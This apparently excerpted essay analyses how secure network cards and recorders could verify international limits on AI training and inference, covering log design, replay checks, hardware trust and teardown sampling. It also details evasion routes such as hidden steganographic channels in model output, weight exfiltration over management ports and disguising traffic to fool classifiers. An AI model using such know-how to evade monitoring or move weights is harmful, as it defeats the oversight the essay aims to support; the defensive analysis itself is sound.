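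A run that stays inside one pod still needs training data and would also save checkpoints. NVIDIA's example uses 100 trillion tokens, which at four bytes each come to 400 TB, or about 150 megabytes per second over a month. TPU 8t racks reach storage through a network called Jupiter, which is separate from Virgo. A recorder on Virgo would miss the data and checkpoints, but one on Jupiter could record them. If nobody could record inside the pod, nacicankaya would therefore fall back on recorders on the storage network and at the edge of the data centre.

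### Other ways in and out

Data can reach an AI chip by several routes that avoid both the scale-up network and the chip's own NIC. The shortest runs through the server's main processor, which also sends the chip its instructions. In a Vera Rubin rack, each main processor serves two AI chips over a link that carries 1.8 TB/s, while those chips' ConnectX cards together carry 0.8 TB/s, counting both directions in each case. Data that reaches the processor without going through the cards could therefore pass quickly into the AI chips.

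Storage is one such route. Supermicro's eight-chip server has eight ConnectX-8 cards and two BlueField-3 cards, and operators commonly use cards like the BlueField-3 to reach storage and management networks. The server also has eight bays for drives that staff can swap while it is running. Thirty-two of these servers have 256 bays, so drives of less than 2 TB each could hold all 400 TB of training data in the earlier example. Someone could carry the data in on those drives, and no network recorder would register it.

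Storage can also connect one group of chips to another. NVIDIA has introduced a system based on BlueField-4 that keeps key-value caches in storage shared by a whole pod. One rack could write a cache there and another could read it, so a scheme that secured only the ConnectX cards would miss the transfer. Google's TPUDirect feature pulls stored data straight into its AI chips. A recorder on the main processor might miss this traffic, so the Verifier would need one on the storage link.

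The server's management module usually has its own network port. It commonly runs at only 1 Gb/s, but that is enough to move Llama 3's 810 GB of weights in less than two hours. Petrie and Aarne note that a plug-in module connects over PCIe and that an operator might be able to give it access to the AI chip's memory. They see this access as a possible advantage for a checking device, but a dishonest owner could also use it to move data.

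For each of these routes, the Verifier would need either a recorder or good evidence that the route is closed. Information can also leave a data centre without using its network, so a complete scheme needs separate defences against that.

### Recording on copper links

None of these measures would record the traffic inside a rack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that the strongest kinds of network tap would need redesigned hardware next to the AI chips. The NVL72's NVLink cables are copper, so an optical splitter won't work on them. nacicankaya describes two devices that might work on copper cables.

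One is a switch chip with a recording port. Every NVLink transfer between chips in an NVL72 rack passes through a switch, which has to convert the electrical signal into digital data before forwarding it. A modified switch could copy a sample of that data to a separate port for the Verifier's recorder. nacicankaya expects the extra circuits to add no delay to the original transfer and to take up little space, about as much as the circuits manufacturers already add for testing. A Vera Rubin rack has 36 NVLink switch chips, so a fairly small number of modified chips would cover all its NVLink traffic. But only NVIDIA could make the change, because it owns the design.

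The other is a recording signal repeater, or retimer. At the highest speeds, a copper link can weaken a signal by up to 45 decibels, to about 1/30,000 of its original power. A repeater reconstructs the digital data and sends out a clean signal. It could also send a copy to a recorder, but standard repeaters have no output for this, so their makers would have to add one. NVIDIA would not have to redesign its switch, but someone would have to fit the repeaters into NVIDIA's racks. In April 2026, nacicankaya expected the first repeaters for the newest links, such as Credo's Blue Heron, to enter production in the third quarter of that year.

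Current repeaters add about 60 nanoseconds per hop, and nacicankaya expects more at the newest speeds. Data going from one chip to another through a switch would cross two cables and lose at least 120 nanoseconds. nacicankaya calls the delay significant, but it may be tolerable for many jobs. Suppose a model with 128 layers has to combine partial results twice per layer for each token it writes, and each time the data make two trips through the switch. The total delay is

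128 × 2 × 2 × 120 nanoseconds ≈ 61 microseconds

per token. That is about 0.6% of the 10 milliseconds that a fast model might take. Programs that send many tiny messages and wait for each reply would suffer more.

The number of cables may be a bigger obstacle. Lockwood reports that a single NVL72 rack contains about 5,000 copper cables, and repeaters on all of them would need space, power and cooling in a rack that already has to get rid of a lot of heat. Encryption would be another obstacle, because a repeater would copy only scrambled data if the operator turned on NVLink encryption. nacicankaya thinks that either device would be costly and complex at best, with at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start.

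Neither solution transfers easily to Google's pods. The TPU 8t pod connects its chips in a three-dimensional torus, a grid whose edges wrap around. Each chip has direct links to its neighbours and passes on data meant for chips farther away, so there is no central packet switch to modify. In recent pods, copper joins the chips within smaller blocks, and optical fibres join the blocks. These fibres are hard to tap because Google sends light both ways through a single fibre and its optical switches already use up much of the signal strength that a splitter would need. Google would probably have to help with any recorder inside the pod, and it might also be the Prover, since it designs the chips and operates many of the data centres that use them.

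### The missing measurement

The product documents from NVIDIA and Google give the capacity of each link but not how much data real jobs send over it. The useful figure for a Verifier is

share = NIC bytes / (NIC bytes + scale-up bytes),

measured on current racks and pods for representative jobs. These should include training a large model across many racks, training a mixture-of-experts model, and answering questions with separate groups of chips for reading and writing. NVIDIA says that its newest NVLink switches report detailed readings for each link while they run, so a cooperative operator could probably collect much of the data with existing equipment. The results would need to state whether the switches were adding up the chips' results in transit, because NVIDIA says that this can cut the traffic from such sums by up to half.

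The operator should repeat each test while trying to make the NIC share as small as possible, and measure how much the job slows down. An average from ordinary jobs would not be enough, because a Prover could rearrange a job to keep more traffic off the cards or use a training method that communicates rarely. If the share for a large training run fell from 6% to almost nothing and the run took only 10% longer, a Verifier could not rely on network cards to find it. The cards would still be useful if the run took ten times as long, because the Prover would have to pay for far more chip time to hide it.

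## What the records could show about a workload

Even a complete log of a network card's transfers is only a list of senders, receivers and hashes. The Verifier has to infer from that list what the chips were doing. How much it can infer depends on what each record contains and on whether anyone can later reproduce the hashed data.

### The contents of a record

nacicankaya counts the exact rules for making records, such as how much data one hash should cover, among the work still to do. As an illustration, a card could make a 100-byte record for every 4 megabytes (MB) it sends.

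| Field | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's ID | 8 bytes | Names the sending card |
| Receiver's ID | 8 bytes | Names the receiving card |
| Counter | 8 bytes | Numbers the blocks sent to this receiver |
| Time | 8 bytes | Gives the moment the block left |
| Length | 4 bytes | Gives the amount of data |
| Hash of the block | 32 bytes | Identifies the data without revealing them |
| Hash of the previous record | 32 bytes | Links the records in a chain |

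A digital signature would add about 64 bytes, so the card might sign only every thousandth record. Because each record contains the hash of the one before it, that signature also protects the previous 999. If the owner deletes record 500, the hash in record 501 no longer matches the record before it. The owner could recompute every later hash, but would then need a new signature on record 1,000, and the signing key never leaves the card. The counter also exposes gaps, as it does in Giantsidi and colleagues' network card.

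Removing records from the end of a chain leaves no trace in the records that remain. An owner could delete the last 300 and claim that the card sent nothing more that day. The card should therefore sign a short closing record at fixed times, perhaps once a minute, even if it has been idle. A missing closing record would mean that the card had failed, or that someone had unplugged it or withheld its log.

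### Checking the sender against the receiver

The receiving card makes its own record of each block, so every transfer between two secure cards should appear in two logs. The Verifier can match the two records by sender, receiver and counter, then compare the lengths and hashes, without needing the data itself.

If both logs list block 17 but give different hashes, someone altered the block on the way or one of the logs is false. If only the sender's log lists it, the network may have lost the block, the receiver may have withheld its record, or the receiver may have no recorder. If only the receiver's log lists it, the sender withheld a record or someone forged the sender's identity. The recorded times should also agree to within the network's normal delay, provided that the cards' clocks are synchronized.

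An owner therefore has to compromise the cards at both ends of a transfer to hide it. If data pass along a line of cards, compromising every second card hides nothing, because each transfer still has an uncompromised card at one end. The comparison is useless against an owner who can compromise every card in a cluster, for example through a flaw that all the cards share.

Ordinary network behaviour would cause some false alarms. Networks drop packets and cards resend them, so the two cards should record a block only after the receiver has confirmed it. Switches that add up gradients in transit cause a more basic mismatch, because the receiver gets a sum whose hash matches nothing that any sender recorded. The switches would have to keep records too. Petrie and Aarne also mention checking incoming data by comparing logs of what the two chips held in memory.

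### Contact, content and replay

Matching logs can support three kinds of evidence, and each one needs more from the Prover than the last.

| Evidence | What the Verifier needs | Rules it could test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact: which chips exchanged data, when and how much | Senders, receivers, times and lengths | Limits on cluster size, separation of clusters | What the work was for |
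| Content: which exact data they exchanged | Hashes, and a known file to compare them with | Use of an approved model or dataset | What the chips did with the data |
| Replay: whether the declared computation produces the recorded data | The data, the code and chips to rerun it on | Inference only, limits on training | Work that left no record |

Contact evidence is enough to check a rule that no more than 5,000 chips may work together, because the Verifier only has to trace which cards are linked. Such evidence cannot show whether a linked group followed a rule about the type of work.

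The Verifier could test whether a server runs an approved model by keeping a list of hashes of that model's weights. The card hashes the weights as the server loads them, and the Verifier compares the results with its list. Both sides have to split the file into blocks at the same points, or none of the hashes will match. A match is strong evidence that the approved file reached the server. A mismatch is harder to interpret because it could mean either that the server loaded a forbidden model or that the approved weights were stored in another number format.

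A rule that allows only inference, the use of a finished model, needs replay to be robust. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims to spend 80% of its computing power on inference and 20% on training, while using the whole facility for one large training run. A list of contacts between chips might raise suspicion, but rerunning a sample of the supposed inference would show whether the declared prompts and model produce the recorded data.

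### A training run as the cards would record it

A model with 70 billion parameters (weights) has 140 GB of gradients at two bytes per parameter. Suppose 1,024 chips train 16 copies of the model, with each copy split across 64 chips. Each chip then holds the gradients for one sixty-fourth of the model, about 2.2 GB, and has to average them with those on the 15 chips that hold the same part of the other copies.

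A common way to do this is ring averaging. The 16 chips form a ring, and each one cuts its 2.2 GB into 16 pieces. In the first 15 rounds, every chip passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers. By then each chip holds one finished sum. In another 15 rounds, the chips pass the finished pieces around until everyone has them all. Each chip therefore sends

2 × 15/16 × 140/64 ≈ 4.1 GB

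per training step, which takes about 82 milliseconds at 400 Gb/s. With one 100-byte record for every 4 MB, its card makes about 1,000 records, or 100 kilobytes (kB), per step. The log is 40,000 times smaller than the traffic.

The length of a step depends on the size of the batch of text. If a batch contains 4 million tokens and each chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations per second, a step takes about 4 seconds. The sending cards would make about 2 terabytes of records per day for the whole run, and the receiving cards would make the same amount. The gradients would come to almost 90,000 terabytes.

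These figures are for the case where all gradient traffic crosses the network cards, as it does when each copy of the model has its own NVL72 rack. If all 16 copies are inside one of Google's pods, cards at the edge of the pod record none of this traffic.

Even when the cards record every gradient, a Verifier relying on the log can underestimate the size of the cluster. Each chip exchanges gradients only with the 15 others in its ring, so the log shows 64 separate groups of 16 chips, and the cluster would appear to comply with a 100-chip cap. NVLink connects the rings inside the racks, where the cards record nothing. The Verifier therefore needs a trustworthy map of which chips share a rack and has to count all the chips in a rack as linked.

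The traffic is also heavy compared with what a model's users generate. Each chip sends about 8 Gb/s, averaged over the 4-second step. In the 256-chip group that nacicankaya describes, 0.77 Gb/s goes to users, or about 3 megabits per second (Mb/s) per chip. The first rate is more than 2,600 times the second. But the smaller figure leaves out any key-value caches and expert traffic that such chips exchange through their cards, so a busy card does not prove training.

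### Recognising training from its traffic

The regularity of the traffic might reveal more than its volume. In this example, every card sends 30 pieces of equal size to the same neighbour every 4 seconds, for weeks. Traffic from a service rises and falls with demand, and its transfer sizes depend on the length of users' prompts. A classifier, a program that sorts workloads by such patterns, might be able to distinguish the example workload from a service using contact evidence alone.

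Petrie and Aarne think a program could probably measure some properties without the developer's help, such as the number of chips and the basic pattern of communication. With data on power use, memory use and details of the code, it might also predict more abstract properties, such as whether a job is reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning would be hard to identify because it spends much of its time generating answers, as a model serving users does. They give no error rates, and say researchers first have to assemble a dataset of permitted and forbidden workloads, develop classifiers on it and try to fool them.

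The error rate would have to be very low. For example, a classifier might recognise 95% of forbidden jobs and wrongly flag 1% of permitted ones. If a data centre runs 10,000 jobs a month and one of them is forbidden, the Verifier will probably catch it, but will also flag about 100 permitted ones. A developer might refuse to reveal one of those jobs just to prove it was permitted. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead build a small harmless job that triggers the same false alarm.

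A dishonest developer could also disguise a forbidden job. In the example, the cards running at full speed need only 82 milliseconds of each 4-second step for the exchange, so the developer could spread the exchange out or fill the gaps with meaningless data. A developer with a copy of the classifier could keep adjusting the job until it passes. The disguise would waste some computing power, which might be enough of a deterrent for some rules.

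Keeping the classifier secret would make this much harder, but rival states may insist on knowing how the test works, and their intelligence services might find out anyway. Petrie and Aarne's better idea is to store the logs and run improved classifiers on them later. A Prover that wants to remain undetected then has to evade classifiers that do not exist yet. One of these could be a language model that looks for signs of disguise. It would run on a secure computer at the Prover's site, so the Prover could be sure that the logs stayed there.

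### Counting the computation behind a model

Some rules limit the total computation used to train a model. A developer can get around them by declaring several unrelated training runs when each one actually continues from the last. This doesn't require disguising anything as inference.

Petrie and Aarne propose that the sending card attach to every transfer a list of all the chips whose work may have influenced the data, with the number of calculations each has done. The receiving card merges this list with its own and keeps the higher number wherever a chip appears in both.

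Calculations are listed separately for each chip because a single running total would count some of them twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 calculations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again to get 5,000. With a list, A has "A: 2,000, B: 1,000", which correctly adds up to 3,000. The list would take up about 30 MB for a million chips and about 30 kB for the 1,024 chips in the example, which is negligible beside the 137 MB pieces that those chips pass around their rings.

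The method needs a count of the local chip's calculations, which the card does not produce itself. The count might come from the chip's performance counters, its code or its power use. Data arriving over NVLink would carry no list, so the cards in a rack might have to treat the whole rack as one source.

The developer could also take a half-trained model out of the cluster and bring it back as "training data", which would reset the count. To prevent this, the cards would hash all data from outside, and an auditor would check samples of the matching files to confirm where they came from. Alternatively, the rules could require outside data to be at least three months old, which the Prover could show by publishing its hash three months before using it. If the limit is 10²⁶ calculations, a developer that wants 10²⁷ would need ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months of waiting.

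### Why a replay may not match

Replay is the most informative of the three kinds of evidence, but two runs of the same program can produce slightly different numbers even when the operator is honest. Chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a chip kept only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 would round back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would change nothing. If it added the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 would round to 1,010.

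An AI chip adds up thousands of numbers for each result, and the order in which it adds them can affect the rounding. That order can depend on the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests the chip is processing together. A replay may therefore differ from the original by only a single bit in one of the 2 million numbers in a 4 MB block. The block's hash would still be completely different and would not show that the replay came close, so a Verifier could not distinguish a harmless rounding difference from a false declaration.

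If recorders stored their sampled transfers, as nacicankaya suggests, the checker could accept a replay whose numbers are close enough to the recorded ones. But a recorder that captured 0.01% of a 256-chip group's link capacity would have to store about 220 terabytes a day. The tolerance would also let the Prover hide data. If the checker ignored the last two bits of every 16-bit number, up to an eighth of the traffic could be hidden data.

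The alternative is to repeat the run exactly. Cankaya and colleagues would require the Prover to log which requests the chips processed together, how they divided the work, the versions of the low-level programs, and the random seeds. A seed is the number from which a program derives its "random" choices, so anyone who has it can repeat them. The checker could then rerun the work on the same type of chip or imitate that chip in software.

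Cankaya and colleagues cite encouraging results on making inference repeatable. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, and Cankaya himself found in 2025 that many fast inference programs already produce bit-for-bit identical results if the chips, the software and the number of requests in a batch stay the same. In April 2026, DeepSeek released software for a large mixture-of-experts model whose answer to one request does not depend on which others share the batch. Cankaya and colleagues describe the loss of speed as "supposedly minimal", which suggests they had not measured it themselves.

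Until exact replay is routine, the remaining tolerance could leak a lot of data. Rinberg and colleagues tested this in 2025 on a model called Qwen3-30B-A3B. Their checker knew the random seeds and wrongly rejected honest output only once in 10,000 cases. According to Cankaya and colleagues, a cheat could still hide up to about 0.5% of the information that a completely free choice of tokens would carry. A free choice from a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens carries about 17 bits, so this comes to roughly 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, the hidden channel would be

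200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which the cheat controls all the output of a fully occupied data centre.

Replaying training would also cost more. In the 1,024-chip example, a piece captured halfway round a ring is already the sum of several copies' gradients, so the checker may have to repeat the work of up to 16 copies. It also needs the weights as they were at that step. If the Prover keeps a checkpoint every 100 steps, the checker has to repeat 50 steps on average, which takes

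50 × 4.1 seconds × 1,024 chips ≈ 58 chip-hours.

Any rounding difference in the early steps would carry over into the later ones. The Prover could avoid the long replay by storing the weights at every step, but that would take about 3,000 terabytes a day.

### What encryption leaves visible

Contact evidence survives encryption because the network can't deliver a packet without its destination and length, but content evidence is usually lost. If the AI chip encrypts data before the network card hashes it, the same weights sent under two different keys will have unrelated hashes, so the hashes can't be checked against a list of approved models. The sender's and receiver's logs will still match each other as long as nothing decrypts the data in between.

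Cankaya and colleagues propose that the Prover store its session keys and hand them over with the data when the Verifier challenges a hash. A key as long as the message can turn any encrypted data into any text of the same length, so a Prover could later invent a key that "decrypts" stolen gradients into harmless chat. Short standard keys make this practically impossible. A Prover could still send secret signals through its choice of keys, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest that both sides generate the keys together by the coin-flip method.

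When a chip hides its keys even from the Prover, nacicankaya says an active tap in the middle of the connection might work around this by decrypting the data from one side and re-encrypting it for the other. He expects this to be more complex and to slow the traffic somewhat.

For now the problem mostly concerns NVIDIA. According to nacicankaya, AI chips from Google, Amazon, AMD, Cerebras and Groq do not encrypt the links between them, and most frontier computing in April 2026 ran on unencrypted internal networks. He expected that direct memory transfers could not be encrypted with little overhead before NVIDIA's Rubin generation. Rubin racks are now in production, so encrypted traffic could soon become more common.

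### Training that rarely communicates

In the gradient example, the copies of a model average their gradients after every step. With some methods, the copies share updates much less often. In Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, for example, each copy trains alone for many steps, often hundreds, before the copies combine their changes.

If the 16 copies in the example exchanged data once every 500 steps, each chip would still send about 4.1 GB, but only every 34 minutes. Its average traffic would fall from 8 Gb/s to 16 Mb/s, just five times the outside traffic of a chip that answers users. A classifier that looked for heavy, constant traffic would probably miss the run.

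A complete log would still contain about 1,000 records per card for every exchange, and those records would link the same racks as before. Random sampling would probably detect the exchanges too. The 1,024 chips pass 30,720 pieces around their rings at each exchange. If each piece has a one in 10,000 chance of being recorded, the probability of missing the whole exchange is (1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁷²⁰, or about 5%. After a second exchange, half an hour later, the probability of having missed both is about 0.2%.

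The greater danger is that rare exchanges could take a route with no recorder. An eight-chip server sends about 33 GB at every exchange. Its 1 Gb/s management port could do that in less than five minutes, well within the 34 minutes available, if the rest of the management network could keep up. An ordinary run could not use this route, because each 4-second step would have to wait several minutes for its gradients. In a low-communication run, an employee could even carry the changes between buildings on portable drives. Low-communication training therefore makes it much more important to close slow side routes. How much a Verifier should worry depends on whether a low-communication run can produce as good a model as an ordinary run at frontier size.

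### Small jobs and sites without recorders

Many jobs need no communication between servers. The 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB, so a single server with eight H100s has more than enough memory to run it, and the chips would communicate entirely over NVLink. The cards might record the weights as they arrive, and then the prompts and answers. If the operator had already loaded the model for a permitted purpose, only the prompts and answers would be evidence of a forbidden use.

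Hidden outputs can be very small. nacicankaya considers a cluster of 100,000 chips that produces 100 million tokens per second. If its owner secretly used 0.1% of that output, the hidden answers would amount to 1.6 to 3.2 Mb/s without the formatting that normally surrounds each token. Contact evidence would be of little use against so small a flow, and the Verifier would have to account for the content of everything that leaves the cluster.

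A verifier could also look for unused capacity. Cankaya and colleagues argue that if enough replays confirm the declared work, the chips would have had no time left for anything else. This requires a good estimate of how fast the declared work should run, because an owner could claim that its software was inefficient and use the spare time for other work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a similar check on memory. If the recorder can also send data to the chips, it could fill most of their memory with random numbers or known weights, then request parts of that data back. Chips that return the right data have little room for a secret model, unless they fetched the data from somewhere else.

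Records cannot show work at a site that has no recorders. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave undeclared chips outside their scheme. An unknown data centre might be detected if it exchanged data with a recorded one, since a card there would log a partner that kept no log. A site that exchanged no data with recorded sites would leave no such trace, and the Verifier would have to find it by other means, such as satellite images, electricity use or a count of the chips sold by factories.

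### How many records to check

Nobody could replay every record, but a random sample can reveal a fairly small violation. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *n* checks find at least one follows the same formula as Shavit's inspections,

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 checks when 0.1% of the records are false. The chance that none of the checks finds a false record is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%, so the Verifier catches the violation 96% of the time. A data centre with ten times as many records needs no more checks for the same chance of detection, as long as the same fraction of its records is false.

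The formula assumes that the Verifier picks each record independently and at random, and that a false record always fails its check. If a skilled forger's records pass half the checks, *p* is effectively 0.05% and the chance of detection falls to about 80%. Picking records in batches can lower the chance much further. Suppose all the false records come from one hour out of 1,000, and the Verifier takes 100 records from each of 32 random hours. It still checks 3,200 records, but it has only a 3% chance of choosing that hour.

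If an owner with 100,000 chips hid the 1,024-chip training run for 30 days by declaring it as ordinary service, the run would occupy 0.084% of the owner's chip time for the year. If the records are spread evenly over the year's chip time, the Verifier would need about 3,600 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. Even if each check took 58 chip-hours, all the checks would use only about 0.02% of that chip time.

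## Whether rival parties could trust the hardware and its records

All these checks assume that the cards recorded the traffic accurately. But the cards sit in the Prover's building, and some company designed them, made them and wrote their firmware. Either the Prover or that company might have a reason to cheat, and the Prover has as much reason as the Verifier to worry about the company.

### What independence requires

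A card is an independent observer only if nobody with a stake in the result can secretly control what it records. This is hard to ensure because a maker can influence a card through its circuit design, its manufacture, and firmware updates for as long as the card is in use.

NVIDIA is the obvious supplier because it has made the ConnectX cards since it bought the network company Mellanox in 2020, but it is also the least suitable because it makes the AI chips that the cards would check. Several other makers of fast network cards also have an interest in AI chips. AMD makes its own AI chips, Broadcom has helped Google design TPUs, and Amazon makes both Nitro cards and Trainium chips. A Verifier could still gain some independence by mixing suppliers, such as by requiring AMD's cards with NVIDIA's chips.

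That would help a regulator that suspects one company, but not China if it wanted to check an American developer, since all four companies are American and answer to the same government. The United States would also object to a card from Huawei. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers this harder case, in which a government might get the chip designer, the factory, the cloud company and the user to collude against the Verifier. No choice of maker would satisfy both sides, so each would need ways to check the card without relying on its maker.

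The designer that signs a card's firmware could change the card's behaviour through an update after inspectors had approved it. The designer might also have had access to the card's private keys when they were created. The parties would therefore need secure key generation and a way to cancel the designer's signing key.

### The Verifier's fear and the Prover's fear

The Verifier fears that the Prover will forge records or alter the card. The Prover might copy the card's signing key, install different firmware or bypass the circuit that counts transfers. The card would then send plausible records while a secret training run went ahead.

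The Prover worries about the card itself. The card may handle gradients and prompts in readable form, so a hidden circuit could leak them. It also sits on the path between servers, so a hidden command could stop a whole cluster, perhaps during a crisis.

Chinese officials have already raised such fears about AI chips. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, which NVIDIA had designed for China to comply with American export controls. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claimed that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. The regulator published no technical evidence of either, and NVIDIA had no practical way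 to prove their absence from a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

A secure card would face the same suspicion. A remote check on a chip's location or firmware reassures the party that receives the report, but it can look like a backdoor to whoever houses the chip.

To address the Prover's fear, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the Prover limit what monitoring devices can send and keep them off the internet, so that nobody can easily send a command to many of them at once. The Prover could also watch the card's reporting line through an optical splitter, as in the Secure Gateway Device. But the card mainly sends data to other machines, and a compromised card could hide secrets in that traffic. A card without an outside connection also couldn't request permission from a central authority to join a cluster.

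### What inspectors can learn from a chip

The most direct way to check the card would be to compare the inside of its chips with the published design, but inspectors can do this with an advanced chip only by destroying it. They image the top layer with a scanning electron microscope, remove it, repeat this for each layer (a modern chip can have up to 100), and then reconstruct the circuit. Harack and colleagues know of no way to prove that an intact chip is identical to one that inspectors have taken apart.

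Even the destructive method can miss a well-hidden change. According to nacicankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing the distribution of its dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so it is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, however, cites work suggesting that careful study of selected areas might reveal some such changes.

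Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. nacicankaya says that researchers have tried and failed for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust. One review found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

Simpler chips are easier to check. Chips made with older manufacturing processes have larger features and fewer layers, and Harack and colleagues say that inspectors can reliably image the simplest of them. They cite a study of individual gates in Intel's Pentium, a 1993 processor with about 3 million transistors. They leave open how complex a chip can be before imaging becomes unreliable.

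Someone has to review the whole circuit, as well as check that the chip matches the published design, because the designer could have planted a flaw in the design itself. Such a review is much more realistic for a small open design than for an entire network card.

Joint manufacture would let each state put observers in the factory. The leading manufacturers would resist this because observers could learn the methods that keep them ahead, but an older factory would have fewer trade secrets to protect. The work would have to start early. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, American and Soviet negotiators relied on equipment for checking missiles as they left a Soviet facility, and its development began years before they signed.

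### Why random teardown helps the Verifier more

Someone could still replace a genuine chip on its way from the factory, so inspectors would need to take apart a sample of finished cards. They should choose cards already in service, because a supplier that knew which cards would go to the laboratory could send genuine chips there and altered ones to the data centre.

For example, an owner with 10,000 cards might want to hide the 1,024-chip training run described earlier, which uses one card per chip. The cards at both ends of a transfer record it, so the owner would have to alter all 1,024 cards to hide every transfer. By the same formula as for Shavit's inspections, inspectors who take apart 28 random cards would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered card, provided they recognise the alteration.

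But a spy may need only one card. If one card in 10,000 is bad, the chance that 28 teardowns include it is 0.28%, and the Prover would have to destroy 9,500 cards to raise that chance to 95%. Harack and colleagues likewise say that sampling can limit attacks that require many altered devices but cannot rule out one device that gives an outsider access to a protected cluster. To guard against spying, the Prover would need to oversee the production of every card or use a design in which one bad card could do little damage.

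### Whether an 800 Gb/s card could use inspectable parts

A network card has to be fast, but chips simple enough to inspect are usually slow. A chip made on an older process might run at 250 million cycles per second, so it would have to process 400 bytes in each cycle to keep up with an 800 Gb/s port. AES encrypts data in 16-byte blocks, and a circuit with a separate stage for every round can accept one block per cycle. The card would therefore need 25 of these circuits for outgoing data and 25 for incoming data.

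They would take up space and use power, but the design would be fairly conventional. Hashing also looks manageable. Based on Cankaya and colleagues' figures for their gateway, 24 hashing circuits could process about 820 Gb/s and would use roughly a quarter of a mid-range FPGA.

The card's connections are harder to check. An 800 Gb/s port typically divides the data among four or eight lanes. With eight lanes, each carries 100 Gb/s, which takes 50 billion pulses per second at two bits per pulse. The receiver has to measure the strength of each pulse after the link has distorted it. As nacicankaya notes, even a simple recorder needs a complex signal processor to turn light into bits. Makers generally use advanced processes for circuits this fast, and inspectors can't check the resulting chips without destroying them. The connection to the AI chip needs similarly fast circuits.

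A designer could try to confine the parts that nobody can inspect. The fast connections could sit on separate chips, with an inspectable chip between them to hold the keys, encrypt the data and make the records. The chip on the network side would then handle only encrypted data. The chip on the AI chip's side would receive unencrypted data but could normally send it out only through the inspectable chip, though it might still leak information by radio or through small changes in timing. The wiring would also be awkward, because at 1 Gb/s per wire the inspectable chip would need 800 wires in each direction on each side, or 3,200 in all.

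An operator could instead replace each fast card with eight 100 Gb/s cards, each as fast as a port on Giantsidi and colleagues' prototype, but the server would need more space, power and switch ports. Harack and colleagues leave open how best to arrange slower, trustworthy hardware without losing much performance. They expect the loss to be greatest in AI chips and the network hardware that connects them, where performance has improved most in recent years.

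An 800 Gb/s card made entirely from chips that inspectors can check therefore looks infeasible for now. A card with an inspectable core is plausible, but someone would have to build one to find out whether it could run at that speed.

### Reprogrammable chips and processors that vote

FPGAs may offer a compromise. An FPGA is a chip with many similar blocks, which the user connects into a circuit after it leaves the factory. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the configuration so that anyone can audit it. The chip's regular structure might also make physical alterations easier to spot. Users could load different configurations that do the same job, to make sabotage at the factory harder.

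The Infodas card for classified networks shows that demanding security authorities can accept a network card built around an FPGA. But its approvals come from Germany, the EU and NATO, which are on the same side as the maker. nacicankaya says that securing the supply chain for such processors takes years and expensive infrastructure even when only one side has to trust them. A rival state would want to repeat the checks itself. It would also have to examine the parts of the FPGA that users cannot reconfigure, such as the circuits that load the configuration.

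Another option is to use several processors, so that no single one has to be honest. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking three from different manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them and accepting the answer that at least two give. In a dispute between two states, each might supply one processor and a neutral country the third. If each processor has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two are compromised is

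3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or about 3%. The Verifier's risk of accepting a false record is much lower than with one processor. But the Prover's risk of a leak may be higher, because all three processors read its data and any of them could leak it. The chance that at least one is compromised is

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271,

or about 27%. Petrie and Aarne also warn that a single compromised processor could sabotage the use of the AI chip. If all three makers use the same factory or design software, they might share a flaw, and the 3% would then be too low.

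Harack and colleagues suggest applying a similar idea to whole recorders. Two or more independently designed recorders would hash the same traffic, but only the Prover's would keep the readable data. If the hashes differed, both parties would know that something was wrong but not which recorder was at fault. A third recorder from a neutral supplier could help them find out. The Prover would still have to restrict what the other recorders could send.

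### Protecting the card in the Prover's building

The Prover could tamper with an uncompromised card after installation. A tamper-responsive housing guards against this with sensors that constantly measure the electrical properties of the conducting mesh in its walls. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, rapid temperature changes and voltage disturbances. A battery keeps all these sensors running when the card has no other power.

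FIPS 140, an American standard, rates the security of cryptographic devices from level 1 to level 4. At level 4, a device has to detect attempts to enter its housing from any direction and respond by erasing its secrets. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with this rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although someone had broken an older IBM device.

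Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current housings, but find it hard to estimate the resources needed per device. That estimate matters more to the Verifier than whether an attack is possible at all. If an expert team needed a month per card, altering 1,024 cards would take it about 85 years. Each card must have its own key, because a team that could extract a key shared by every card would need to break only one.

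A card can also derive its key from the housing. Small differences in manufacturing give each housing's mesh slightly different electrical properties, which the card can measure and turn into a secret key. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function. Cutting into the housing changes the measurements, so the card can no longer produce the right key. This method doesn't need a battery, because there is no permanent copy of the key to erase.

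It has weaknesses, however. Producing the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. The key also passes through the card's circuits whenever the card uses it, and an attacker might read it there with a tiny probe or a laser. A card that signs records all day would give an attacker many chances to do this. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding active sensors and placing the sensitive wires where nobody could reach them without first destroying the mesh.

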